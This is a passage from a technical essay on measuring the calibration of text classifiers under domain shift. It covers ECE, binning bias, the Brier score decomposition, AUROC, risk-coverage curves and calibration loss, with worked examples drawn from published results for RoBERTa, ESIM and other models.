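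In practice, ECE often equals the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tests a small model on HANS, a set of inference pairs designed to catch classifiers that rely on overlap between the sentences. Mean confidence was 87.6%, accuracy was 66.3% and ECE was 21.3 points, exactly the difference. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) lists the gap and the ECE for four groups of predictions. The two figures agree in the larger groups, of 681 and 270 predictions. In a group of 89, ECE is 13.7 points and the gap is 8.3, and in a group of 25 they are 15.4 and 11.7. With so few predictions, chance alone probably puts some bins on the opposite side of the reliability diagram's diagonal from the rest.

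Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, prove the inequality in a form that shows what a fall in accuracy does. Let $o$ be the mean confidence in wrong predictions and $u$ the mean doubt about right ones, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. Then

$$\bigl|\,o \cdot \mathbb{P}(\text{wrong}) - u \cdot \mathbb{P}(\text{right})\,\bigr| \le \text{ECE}$$

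The left side is the same gap as before. The first product is the part of mean confidence that comes from wrong predictions, and the second is accuracy minus the part that comes from right predictions. In a calibrated classifier, the two products must be equal. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time, with a mean confidence of 60% when it is wrong and 85% when it is right. The products are 0.2 × 0.60 and 0.8 × 0.15, both 0.12, so the gap is zero. If accuracy falls to 60% and these two confidence levels stay the same, mean confidence drops to 75% because more of the predictions are wrong. That is 15 points above accuracy, so ECE is at least 15 points.

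### Lost accuracy turns into calibration error

If a classifier is overconfident in every bin before and after a shift, the rise in ECE equals the fall in accuracy minus the fall in mean confidence. If mean confidence stays the same, each point of lost accuracy adds a point of ECE.

Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, give a clear example, though from question answering rather than classification. Their system retrieves passages from Wikipedia and uses BERT to pick out an answer. They trained it on the Natural Questions dataset and tested it on both that dataset and HotpotQA. They report the average error separately for right and wrong answers, so mean confidence can be calculated from those figures without using ECE.

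| Test questions | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.2 | 65.7 | 30.4 |
| HotpotQA | 24.5 | 68.9 | 44.4 |

Confidence rose slightly on the unfamiliar questions. Of the 14-point increase in ECE, 10.7 points came from lost accuracy and 3.3 points from added confidence.

Si and colleagues also resampled their data to make the system right on 50% or 10% of the questions. ECE was 34 points at 50% accuracy and 70 at 10%. The resampling changed only the mix of right and wrong answers, so ECE can rise sharply without any change in the model's output for a given text. If every bin was overconfident, mean confidence fell from about 84% to 80% simply because the sample contained more wrong answers.

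### Recovering mean confidence from published tables

Few papers report mean confidence, but under the same-direction assumption, an overconfident classifier's mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. The table below applies this to Desai and Durrett's results for RoBERTa and ESIM.

| Shift | Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Implied mean confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | RoBERTa | 91.2 → 78.8 | 1.9 → 3.6 | 93.2 → 82.4 |
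| | ESIM | 88.3 → 60.9 | 1.3 → 12.8 | 89.7 → 73.7 |
| Quora → TwitterPPDB | RoBERTa | 91.1 → 86.7 | 2.3 → 9.6 | 93.4 → 96.3 |
| | ESIM | 87.8 → 84.0 | 3.7 → 8.4 | 91.4 → 92.4 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | RoBERTa | 82.5 → 41.7 | 1.8 → 11.9 | 84.2 → 53.6 |
| | ESIM | 52.1 → 32.1 | 7.0 → 19.6 | 59.1 → 51.7 |

On MNLI, RoBERTa has a much lower ECE than ESIM, even though ESIM's confidence fell further, by 16 points compared with 11. ESIM ended up badly overconfident because its accuracy fell by 27 points. RoBERTa did better relative to its loss of accuracy, as its confidence fell 86% as much as its accuracy, compared with only 58% for ESIM.

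RoBERTa's ECE is similar on TwitterPPDB (about 10 points) and HellaSWAG (about 12), but the implied confidences suggest different problems. On HellaSWAG, confidence fell by about 31 points and accuracy fell by even more. On TwitterPPDB, confidence seems to have risen by about 3 points while accuracy fell. Someone who watched only average confidence would have noticed trouble on HellaSWAG but would have thought the tweets were slightly easier than the Quora questions.

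These figures assume that every bin was overconfident. Desai and Durrett provide some independent evidence for this in RoBERTa's case. They searched for the number to divide its logits by for the best calibration, and it was above 1 on all six datasets, which means that confidence was too high overall, though not necessarily in every bin. If some bins were underconfident, RoBERTa's mean confidence on MNLI was between 78.8% and 82.4%. Desai and Durrett say only that ESIM is overconfident out-of-domain, but its in-domain ECE on SNLI is so low that its mean confidence there must be within 1.3 points of its accuracy even if some bins were underconfident.

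The assumption is most likely to fail for models that are already close to calibrated, because they tend to be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. After Si and colleagues rescaled their system's confidence, its ECE on Natural Questions was 4.7, but its mean confidence and accuracy differed by only 1.1 points.

### Constant, cautious and near-certain classifiers

Suppose a classifier is right on 79% of target-domain texts and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.79. All predictions land in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so ECE is zero. A second classifier with the same accuracy gives 60% of its predictions a confidence of 0.95 and the rest 0.55, and it is right 95% and 55% of the time in these two groups. Its ECE is also zero. With the second classifier, a company could accept the 600 most confident labels in every 1,000 and expect 30 errors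 among them. The first classifier has no refinement, meaning its confidence scores can't be used to choose between one text and another.

Pavlovic describes a model that labels every picture "cat" with a confidence of 0.7, in a collection where seven pictures out of ten show cats. Its ECE is zero because its confidence equals its accuracy, even though it can't tell which pictures show cats. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) advises comparing ECE mainly between models with high accuracy, because a model that has failed to learn anything can still have a low ECE.

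Si and colleagues tried this on their question-answering system by replacing every confidence with 35.75%, the system's accuracy on held-out Natural Questions data. This method had the lowest ECE of all those they compared, both in-domain and on HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, its ECE was 11.25, which is 35.75 minus the accuracy of 24.50, while the system's own confidences had an ECE of 44.4.

A constant like this is a useful baseline for the encoders too. If a classifier gave every target-domain prediction a confidence equal to its in-domain accuracy, its ECE would equal the drop in accuracy. For RoBERTa, that would be 12.4 points on MNLI and 40.8 on HellaSWAG, far worse than its actual ECEs of 3.6 and 11.9. On TwitterPPDB it would be only 4.4 points, less than half of the actual 9.6, so RoBERTa's accuracy on Quora was a better guide to how often it was right about tweets than its probabilities were.

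Less extreme versions occur in current language models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared the confidence a model states in words with how often ten sampled answers agree, using the same 842 questions for both. Stated confidence had the lower ECE, 3.7 against 7.0, because it stayed near the models' overall accuracy of 28%. But its refinement, measured by how far accuracy varies with confidence, was only half that of sampling agreement.

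ECE can also be misleading when a classifier starts out underconfident. Suppose a classifier has a mean confidence of 82% and an accuracy of 90% on its source domain, and is underconfident in every bin. Its ECE is 8 points. In a new domain, accuracy falls to 78% and mean confidence to 77%, so ECE can be as low as 1 point. Judged by ECE alone, the shift seems to have fixed the classifier's calibration. But confidence fell by only 5 points while accuracy fell by 12, a weaker response than RoBERTa's on MNLI, where ECE rose. ECE fell here because the classifier was underconfident to begin with. If a harder domain lowered accuracy by another 12 points and confidence by another 5, the classifier would be overconfident, with 66% accuracy, 72% confidence and an ECE of at least 6 points. Label smoothing, which trains a classifier towards targets slightly below certainty, can produce this pattern.

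The last case is a classifier whose confidence is almost always near 100%. If mean confidence is 99% and every bin is overconfident, ECE is 99 minus accuracy, or one point less than the error rate. At 95% accuracy it is 4 points, and at 80% it is 19. Comparing such classifiers by ECE, or comparing one of them across domains, is therefore nearly the same as comparing accuracy. Some fine-tuned language models come close to this. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), for example, a Llama model had an ECE within 3 points of its error rate on three unfamiliar datasets.

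Uniformly high confidence can also give a deceptively low ECE where accuracy is high, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes. A classifier that assigns 100% confidence to every prediction and is right 97% of the time has an ECE of 3, about the same as RoBERTa on MNLI.

A classifier's confidence can also separate right from wrong predictions well even when its ECE is high. If it assigns 99.9% confidence to its right predictions and 98% to its wrong ones, a threshold between the two would catch every error, but its ECE would still be close to its error rate. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes a milder version of this in several open language models.

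### Errors that cancel within a bin

ECE takes absolute values over whole bins, so errors within a bin can offset each other. Suppose half the predictions in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8 have a confidence of 0.72 and are right 92% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.78 and are right 58% of the time. Each half is off by 20 points, in opposite directions. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so it adds nothing to ECE, although splitting it at 0.75 would reveal the 20-point error in each half.

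The same inequality applies within each bin, where errors of opposite sign can cancel. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) calls this internal compensation and proves that binned ECE equals the finer-grained error only if all the errors within each bin have the same sign. Otherwise binned ECE is lower, which is one reason ECE depends on the choice of bins.

Narrower bins can't separate predictions that have exactly the same confidence. The classifier in the earlier example reports 0.8 for both sports and financial stories, which is too low for the first and too high for the second, but its measured calibration error on an even mixture is zero however narrow the bins. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) finds that large language models can be much worse calibrated on individual domains than on all of them together. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026)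 similarly say in *JUCAL* that classifiers that are calibrated on average are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs and underconfident on familiar ones.

MNLI is a mixture of genres, so RoBERTa's calibration errors on telephone conversations and travel guides could be larger than its overall ECE of 3.6. Lane describes a version of the reliability diagram that would help reveal such errors. It divides each bin into two groups of inputs, chosen so that their accuracies differ as much as possible, and plots them separately. Few papers use it, and it requires access to the inputs as well as the probabilities.

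Si and colleagues also use "cancellation" for a different effect. On HotpotQA, rescaling put all of their system's confidences between 0.1 and 0.5, so right and wrong answers shared the same bins. They count a right answer with a confidence of 0.4 as underconfident by 0.6 and a wrong one as overconfident by 0.4, and object that these errors cancel when ECE averages over a bin. But if 40% of the answers at that confidence are right, the system is calibrated by the usual definition. Their objection is a fair criticism of the system's poor refinement, which ECE was never meant to measure. The sports and finance example is more serious, because there the confidence is wrong for two groups that a user could tell apart in advance.

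### Does a low ECE mean that a model recognises a new domain?

Desai and Durrett write that calibration gives at least a signal that a model "knows what it doesn't know". It is tempting to go further and read a low ECE on a target domain as evidence that the model has noticed the change of domain. Spelled out, the argument would run as follows:

1. Model A has a lower ECE on the target domain than model B.
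2. So A's confidence matches its accuracy there more closely, at least on average within bins.
3. If A's confidence matches its accuracy there, it must have fallen in response to the unfamiliar text.
4. A model whose confidence falls in response to unfamiliar text knows, in the relevant sense, that it is outside its domain.
5. Therefore A knows better than B that it is outside its domain.

Premise 1 is a measurement, premise 2 is roughly what ECE means, and premise 4 can stand as a definition. The argument fails at premise 3. ECE on the target domain is computed only from target-domain predictions, which don't show how confident the model was on its source domain. A low value may mean that confidence fell, that accuracy held up, or that confidence was too low to begin with. RoBERTa and ESIM on MNLI are a counterexample to the whole argument. If the confidences recovered above are about right,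 ESIM's confidence changed more on the new text, yet its ECE was still 3.5 times RoBERTa's.

Even a fall in confidence from SNLI to MNLI would not show that the change of domain caused it. MNLI may contain more hard pairs, and RoBERTa is presumably less confident about hard pairs from SNLI too. Showing an effect of domain would require comparing confidence on SNLI and MNLI pairs of similar difficulty.

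Calibration also conflicts with using low confidence to signal unfamiliar text. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) says that a well-calibrated model should be highly uncertain about data that differ significantly from its training data. This makes sense for a text that fits none of the labels. But RoBERTa labels 79% of the MNLI pairs correctly. If it kept that accuracy while lowering its confidence to near one third, the minimum for three labels, its ECE would be about 45 points. A calibrated classifier with that accuracy should average about 79% confidence on MNLI, whether or not the text is new to it.

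A low ECE doesn't prove that a model reasons soundly either. *The Reliability Paradox* (2024) found that fine-tuned language models with lower calibration error often had not learned decision rules that generalise better. In those cases, the low error reflected confident predictions based on shortcuts, such as particular keywords. Accuracy and confidence both stay high if a shortcut works equally well in the new domain, but if it stops working, accuracy can fall sharply while confidence stays high. This seems to have happened on HANS, where the small model's errors were concentrated on pairs in which the hypothesis repeats a stretch of the premise but doesn't follow from it.

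### The case for ECE

A low target-domain ECE is still useful to the many users who only need the average confidence to be right, whatever the reason. Suppose a company runs RoBERTa, fine-tuned on SNLI, on 10,000 unlabelled pairs like those in MNLI. With a mean confidence of 82.4%, it would expect 1,760 errors and get about 2,120. With ESIM it would expect 2,630 and get about 3,910. It would underestimate errors by 360 with RoBERTa and 1,280 with ESIM, which is each model's ECE multiplied by the number of pairs. Someone deciding how many reviewers to hire would be right to prefer RoBERTa for this reason, as well as for its higher accuracy.

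The guarantee also applies to thresholds. If a system accepts all predictions above some bin edge, the actual and expected numbers of mistakes among them differ by at most the ECE times the total number of predictions. With an ECE of 3.6 points, the difference is at most 36 for every 1,000 messages processed. This holds only while the new messages resemble the ones used to measure ECE, and measuring it requires labels from the target domain. The constant classifier also satisfies the guarantee, but a threshold then accepts either every message or none.

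Si and colleagues tested the benefit by asking 20 annotators, five in each of four conditions, to judge whether each of 100 answers from their system was right. The annotators' score combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers that the annotators accepted.

| Confidence shown | ECE | Annotators' score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.46 |
| raw | 30.4 | 0.48 |
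| rescaled | 4.7 | 0.54 |
| 0 or 1, from consistency during training | 33.1 | 0.58 |

Rescaled confidence helped the annotators more than raw confidence, which supports the defenders of ECE. Yet they did best with a method whose ECE was as bad as that of raw confidence. That method shows 1 when enough earlier versions of the model gave the same answer and 0 otherwise, which suits a yes-or-no judgement. With five people per condition, the differences between methods are only suggestive. Si and colleagues also accept that some applications need intermediate confidence values to convey uncertainty. A reviewer deciding which answers to trust mostly needs refinement, meaning confidence that separates correct answers from wrong ones. A low ECE is most useful to someone estimating the number of errors in a large batch, because that estimate depends on the average confidence being right.

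## Comparing the confidence of models that differ in accuracy

A classifier that gives every text the same confidence can have a perfect ECE, so ECE alone is a poor basis for choosing between models. ECE also depends on how the analyst bins the confidence scores, and the effect of that choice varies with the model's accuracy.

### How the bins change the result

Most studies use bins of equal width, such as ten bins each 0.1 wide. Fine-tuned classifiers tend to give high confidence to most texts, so the top bin may hold most of the test set while the lower bins hold only a few predictions. Equal-count binning, also called equal-mass or adaptive binning, instead sorts the predictions by confidence and splits them into groups of the same size.

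Measured ECE differs from the true calibration error for two reasons, which work in opposite directions. Errors that cancel within a bin make it too low. Chance makes it too high, because the share of right predictions in a small bin will differ from the confidence even if the model is perfectly calibrated, and the absolute value counts every such difference as an error. For a calibrated bin of $n$ predictions with confidence $p$, the average gap due to chance is roughly

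$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Even in a perfectly calibrated model, sampling noise creates a gap between a bin's measured accuracy and its mean confidence. With 50 predictions in a bin, the expected absolute gap is 3.4 percentage points at 90% accuracy and 5.5 points at 60%. A model that stayed perfectly calibrated while its accuracy fell from 90% to 60% could therefore show a rise of about two points in ECE.

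Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, demonstrated the problem by simulating predictions from a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences resembled those of a real image classifier. With 200 predictions and 15 equal-width bins, the measured error was consistently well above zero. Equal-count bins gave less biased estimates, and the best number of bins grew with sample size. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using as many equal-count bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. They justify this rule only for test data without a domain shift, and a shift could easily invalidate it, for example if a shortcut makes the most confident predictions wrong.

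Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, bound the bias of ECE for equal-width and equal-mass bins and derive the number of bins that minimises it. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that, for a version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, the bias from chance becomes negligible when there are few bins relative to the sample size. By this standard, Desai and Durrett's use of ten bins for 4,907 MNLI pairs is fairly safe. At RoBERTa's accuracy, chance would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of at most about 1.5 points, far too little to explain ESIM's 12.78.

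In a comparison of many models, the choice of bins can reverse the conclusion. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against error rate for a family of image classifiers that differed in size and pretraining, after rescaling each model's confidence. The points lay close to a straight line, but the number of bins determined whether the line sloped up or down. More bins favoured the more accurate models. For squared gaps, Minderer and colleagues give the upward bias in a bin of $n_i$ predictions as

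$$\frac{1}{n_i}\bigl(\mathbb{V}[A] + \mathbb{V}[C] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[C,A]\bigr)$$

where $A$ is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and $C$ is the confidence. In an accurate model, $A$ varies less and tends to follow confidence more closely, and both reduce the bias. The set of models that no other model beat on both accuracy and ECE rarely changed with the bins, which is a good reason to look at the two together.

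Results from an October 2026 study by Xie and colleagues show a similar reversal for text. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on easy school science questions and tested it on 1,000 four-choice questions from SciQ, another science dataset. They used 20 bins and averaged three runs.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE, equal-width | ECE, equal-count |
|---|---|---|---|
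| Ordinary | 92.43 ± 0.35 | 6.72 ± 0.39 | 6.64 ± 0.42 |
| Label smoothing | 90.90 ± 0.90 | 4.98 ± 0.82 | 7.65 ± 0.20 |

Label smoothing gives a lower ECE than ordinary training with equal-width bins but a higher one with equal-count bins. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE doesn't depend on how the bins are chosen. The ordinary model's two figures are nearly equal, so it is probably overconfident at almost every confidence level. The smoothed model's figures differ by 2.7 points, which suggests that its equal-width bins mix overconfident and underconfident predictions, whose errors cancel. Its confidences probably cluster just below 1, where equal-width bins group many of them together and equal-count bins separate them. Chance may also inflate the equal-count figure, since each of those bins holds only 50 predictions. These results don't settle which model is better calibrated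 on SciQ. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on SciQ itself, label smoothing gave the lower ECE with both kinds of bins, but the difference was 3.3 points with equal-width bins and only 0.5 with equal-count bins.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score for correctness doesn't need bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome $a_i$ is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one:

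$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{p}_i - a_i)^2$$

Lower is better. If a model has a 60% chance of being right about a text, its expected score on that text is lowest when its confidence is 0.6. When a model uses only a few distinct confidence values, the score splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_m w_m(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_m w_m\,\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

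Here each $m$ is a group of predictions with the same confidence, and $w_m$ is that group's share of all predictions. The refinement term is low when the predictions in each group are either nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

Suppose two models are both right on 60% of target-domain texts. Model A gives every prediction a confidence of 0.6. Model B gives half of its predictions a confidence of 0.9, and 85% of those are right. It gives the other half a confidence of 0.5, and 35% of those are right.

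| Model | ECE | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 10 | 0.0125 | 0.1775 | 0.19 |

B is overconfident by 5 percentage points in one group and 15 in the other, but the mean of these squared errors is only 0.0125. B gains five times as much by separating right predictions from wrong ones.

Real classifiers rarely give two texts exactly the same confidence. As Lane explains, if every prediction has its own confidence value, the calibration term equals the whole score, so the split is not useful. Analysts then have to group the predictions into bins, which brings back the problems of the previous section. These problems do not affect the total score.

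### Why a proper score is a sensible total

In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) explain a proper score as the cost to a user of making the best decisions the probabilities allow. Suppose a wrong label costs a company 1 and having a person check a text costs 0.2. The company should accept a label only if its confidence is above 0.8. With A, it would check every text, at a cost of 0.20 per text. With B, it would accept half of the labels, 15% of them wrong, and check the rest, at a cost of 0.175 per text.

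B is cheaper when a check costs between 0.15 and 0.50. A is cheaper only between 0.10 and 0.15, where B's overconfidence leads the company to accept labels it should have checked. At all other prices the two cost the same. Averaged over all prices from 0 to 1, B saves 0.025 per text, exactly half the difference between the Brier scores.

When models differ in accuracy, the Brier score for correctness is misleading by itself, because the average loss is half the sum of that score and the error rate. BERT is right on 34.5% of HellaSWAG questions and RoBERTa on 41.7%. If each gave a constant confidence equal to its accuracy, BERT would score 0.226 and RoBERTa 0.243, so the less accurate model would seem better. The full Brier score avoids this by comparing the probabilities of all the labels with the right answer. If both models spread their remaining probability evenly over the other three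 endings, RoBERTa would have the better full score.

Raw scores are also hard to compare across domains. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends dividing a score by that of a naive classifier, which ignores the text and always gives each label a probability equal to its overall frequency. A result above 1 means the classifier is worse than this baseline. The naive Brier score is 0.233 on the Quora data, where 37% of pairs are duplicates, and 0.157 on the Twitter test set, where 19.5% are paraphrases. A Brier score of 0.18 would therefore be better than the baseline on Quora but worse on Twitter.

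Ferrer prefers log loss as a default because it heavily penalises a classifier that gives the true label a probability near zero. Lane objects that a single mislabelled item can then greatly affect the result. The Brier score is probably safer for the paraphrase datasets, whose labels are noisy.

### Measures of ranking

AUROC for correctness is the usual measure of how well confidence ranks predictions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking gets 1 and random confidence gets 0.5. Model A gets 0.5 and model B gets 0.76.

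AUROC doesn't measure calibration. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) points out that it's also unsuitable for comparing models that make different errors. Each model's own right and wrong predictions define the ranking problem, so the AUROCs of two such models are scores on different problems.

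A hypothetical model C shows how misleading this can be. Like B, it gives half of its predictions a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 85% of them. It gives the rest a confidence of 0.8 and is right on 80% of those.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 60 | 60 | 82.5 |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy (points) | 0 | +10 | +2.5 |
| Brier score for correctness | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.145 |
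| AUROC for correctness | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Reversed pairs (% of all pairs) | 0 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Area under risk-coverage curve | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

C has a much lower AUROC than B because it avoids most of the errors that B's low confidence made easy to spot. The lower AUROC is not a reason to prefer B, because C never makes more errors than B, however many of each model's most confident labels a user accepts.

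Reversed pair proportion, which Xiao and colleagues used for their five encoders, is the share of prediction pairs in which a wrong prediction has higher confidence than a right one. Model A scores zero, the best possible value, because it gives every text the same confidence. The measure also depends heavily on accuracy. If confidence were random, about 24% of all pairs would be reversed at 60% accuracy and under 5% at 95%. A low figure can therefore mean that the model ranks its predictions well, that it makes few errors, or that it gives many texts the same confidence.

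A risk-coverage curve is closer to what a user needs. *Post-Abstention* (2023) defines coverage as the share of texts that a system answers and risk as the error rate on those texts. The curve plots risk against coverage as the system lowers its confidence threshold and answers more texts. B's risk is 15% at 50% coverage and 40% at full coverage. A can only choose at random which texts to answer, so its risk is 40% at every level of coverage. The area under the curve summarizes the results in one number, and a lower number is better.

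The area under the curve depends on accuracy, so a model can have a smaller area just by making fewer errors, even if its confidence is useless for ranking. That is reasonable when choosing a model to deploy, but it means the area doesn't measure the quality of the confidence alone. The curve also doesn't reflect calibration, so a user can't use it to find the threshold that will give 50% coverage or 15% risk in a new domain. Plotting accuracy against the confidence threshold would reflect calibration, but Ashukha and colleagues advise against using this plot to compare models, because two models can accept very different numbers of items at the same threshold.

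Accuracy may matter more than calibration when a system can decline to label some inputs. Minderer and colleagues compared pairs of image classifiers, one more accurate and the other with lower ECE, and applied a fixed penalty for each picture the system declined to label. In one pair, the error rates differed by 8 points and the ECEs by 0.9. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty until the system declined more than 70% of the pictures, and the same held for the other families they tested. A smaller difference in accuracy, or a larger one in ECE, could change the result.

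### How much recalibration could remove

Is an ECE of 10 points a serious problem? Ferrer argues that ECE can't answer this, because it doesn't show how much better the probabilities could be. The alternative is calibration loss, which a developer calculates as follows:

1. Compute a proper score for the original probabilities.
2. Fit a simple correction to the probabilities, using labelled data outside the test set.
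3. Apply the correction to the test predictions and compute the same score again.
4. Subtract the new score from the original one.

Calibration loss is the part of the Brier score that recalibration could remove, and it can be expressed as a percentage of the original score. A perfect correction would change model B's confidences from 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.85 and 0.35. Its Brier score would fall from 0.19 to 0.1775, a calibration loss of 0.0125, or 6.6% of the score. The other 93.4% would remain, and reducing it would require a better classifier. B's ECE of 10 points makes its calibration look much worse.

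Calibration loss depends on the correction used to measure it. Ferrer usually multiplies the logarithms of the probabilities by one number, adds a constant for each label and applies the softmax again. Temperature scaling is the same method without the constants. A poorly fitting correction will make calibration loss too low or even negative, while one fitted on the test set can make it too high. Ferrer considers this dependence unavoidable and points out that ECE also contains a correction, because it replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. That correction uses the test labels, and users seldom think of it as a choice.

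Domain shift adds another difficulty, because fitting the correction requires labels from the target domain. Calibration loss then measures how much a developer could improve the score by collecting those labels. A user without them has to use the original probabilities, and the score stays the same.

Ashukha and colleagues use a similar idea to compare models, reporting each model's log loss at its best temperature so that the ranking doesn't depend on an easily corrected error. To avoid fitting and testing on the same items, they split the test set in half, fit the temperature on one half and score the model on the other, then repeat this with the halves swapped and with new splits. On their in-domain image data, the resulting score had a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy, so for most models it added little information beyond accuracy.

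Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration measures are useful for diagnosing a system during development but should not be used to evaluate it. That goes too far for shifted text, where a low ECE still helps users estimate the number of errors in a large batch. Their argument is much stronger when users are choosing a model for decisions about individual texts.

### Low ECE and shortcut cues

None of these measures shows why a model is right. *The Reliability Paradox* linked low ECE to reliance on shortcuts. The study fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, DeBERTa and BART on eight classification datasets and averaged five runs for each.

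For every prediction, the researchers estimated which three words had contributed most to the model's output. They also listed the 5% of words most strongly associated with each label in the data. They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if its top words were also on the list for the predicted label. By this definition, more than half of the predictions relied on shortcuts for every model and dataset.

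BERT's results on AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, show most clearly that a model can have low ECE and still rely heavily on shortcuts. Its ECE was 1 point, yet 97% of its predictions counted as shortcuts. The study also claims more broadly that models with lower ECE tend to rely on shortcuts more, but the evidence for this is weak. On TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, BERT had both the highest share of shortcuts and by far the highest ECE, 39 points. On tweets labelled for irony, DeBERTa was highest on both.

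Some of the ECE figures also look wrong. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, all five models had an ECE of 44 to 47 points, although their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.90 or higher. With two labels, confidence can't fall below 0.5, so the models would have to be almost undecided about nearly every sentence to get such a large ECE. The researchers may have compared the probability of one fixed label with the accuracy of the prediction. Even a well-calibrated classifier would then get a high ECE, and a more accurate one would get a higher ECE. This could produce the reported pattern on the four two-label datasets without any connection to shortcuts.

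The study's definition of a shortcut is also broad. It includes "awesome" in a positive review, although the word is good evidence that the review is positive. The study had no test set from another domain, so it did not measure whether the flagged predictions fail after a shift. Testing that would require a target domain where the cue words are no longer associated with the same labels.

### What to report for shifted text

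A comparison should report accuracy first, for both the source and the target domain, since every other measure here depends on it. Alongside accuracy, it should report mean confidence minus accuracy, with its sign. This difference requires no bins and shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall. Readers can also add it to accuracy to see how far mean confidence moved between the domains. Because overconfidence on some predictions can cancel underconfidence on others, a reliability diagram or an ECE with stated bins is still worth including.

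A study also needs a proper score over all the labels, preferably divided by the naive score for the same domain. This score is the best single basis for choosing between models whose probabilities will guide decisions about individual texts. For systems that pass doubtful cases to people, a risk-coverage curve shows how many errors remain at each workload. AUROC is also useful for comparing versions of one model that make the same predictions, such as before and after a change to its confidences, but it is much less useful for comparing models that make different errors.

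All of these figures need confidence intervals. Training with several random seeds shows how much the results vary between runs, but the runs usually share one test set, so their spread leaves out the variation due to the choice of test texts. Xie and colleagues' three ordinary runs had a standard deviation of 0.35 points in accuracy on SciQ. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 92%, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 0.85 points. Lane describes bootstrapping as a remedy, which means drawing many new test sets from the original with replacement and recalculating the measure on each. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives a method for the squared version of ECE. When two models share a test set, the analyst should resample the same texts for both and calculate the interval for the difference between their results.

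## Whether fine-tuning erases calibration that pretraining supplied

RoBERTa was overconfident on all three of Desai and Durrett's target datasets. He et al. attribute such overconfidence to forgetting. They argue that the pretrained model gives well-calibrated probabilities for words, and that fine-tuning distorts the features behind them. But training on log loss also raises confidence in networks that were never pretrained, so forgetting is needed as an explanation only if it accounts for something that log loss alone does not.

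### Why confidence keeps rising after accuracy levels off

*Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) separates a set of logits into a direction and a size. The direction determines the predicted label, and once the label is correct, the optimiser can still lower the loss by increasing the size. For the football pair, with logits of 3, 1 and −1, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.14 to 0.018, and tripling them cuts it to 0.0025. *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) points out that log loss never reaches its minimum, so the push towards certainty weakens but never stops. The gradient on each logit is the predicted probability minus the target. For the entailment logit, the size of this gradient falls from 0.133 to 0.018 when the logits are doubled.

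The same growth can do harm on test data. Suppose every test pair has these three logits, and the correct label has the highest logit in 90% of pairs and the middle logit in the other 10%. Doubling all the logits leaves accuracy at 90% but raises confidence from 86.7% to 98.2%, so a classifier that was 3 points underconfident becomes 8 points overconfident. The test log loss rises from 0.34 to 0.42, whereas on a training set where the classifier labels every pair correctly, the log loss falls from 0.14 to 0.02.

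Image classifiers behave similarly. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), a ResNet's test log loss rose sharply late in training while its training log loss kept falling. *ESD* (2023) shows the same pattern in calibration, with ECE approaching zero on the training set but rising on the test set. Stopping earlier reduces accuracy, though. Guo and colleagues found that test error on CIFAR-100 fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting log loss.

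The logit-normalisation study also found that logits grow on both familiar and unfamiliar images, which is unsurprising because the same final weights multiply the features of every input. A classifier whose logits grow as it is fitted to Quora questions will tend to produce larger logits on tweets too.

### The link with the generalisation gap

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, split test ECE in the way statisticians usually split test error:

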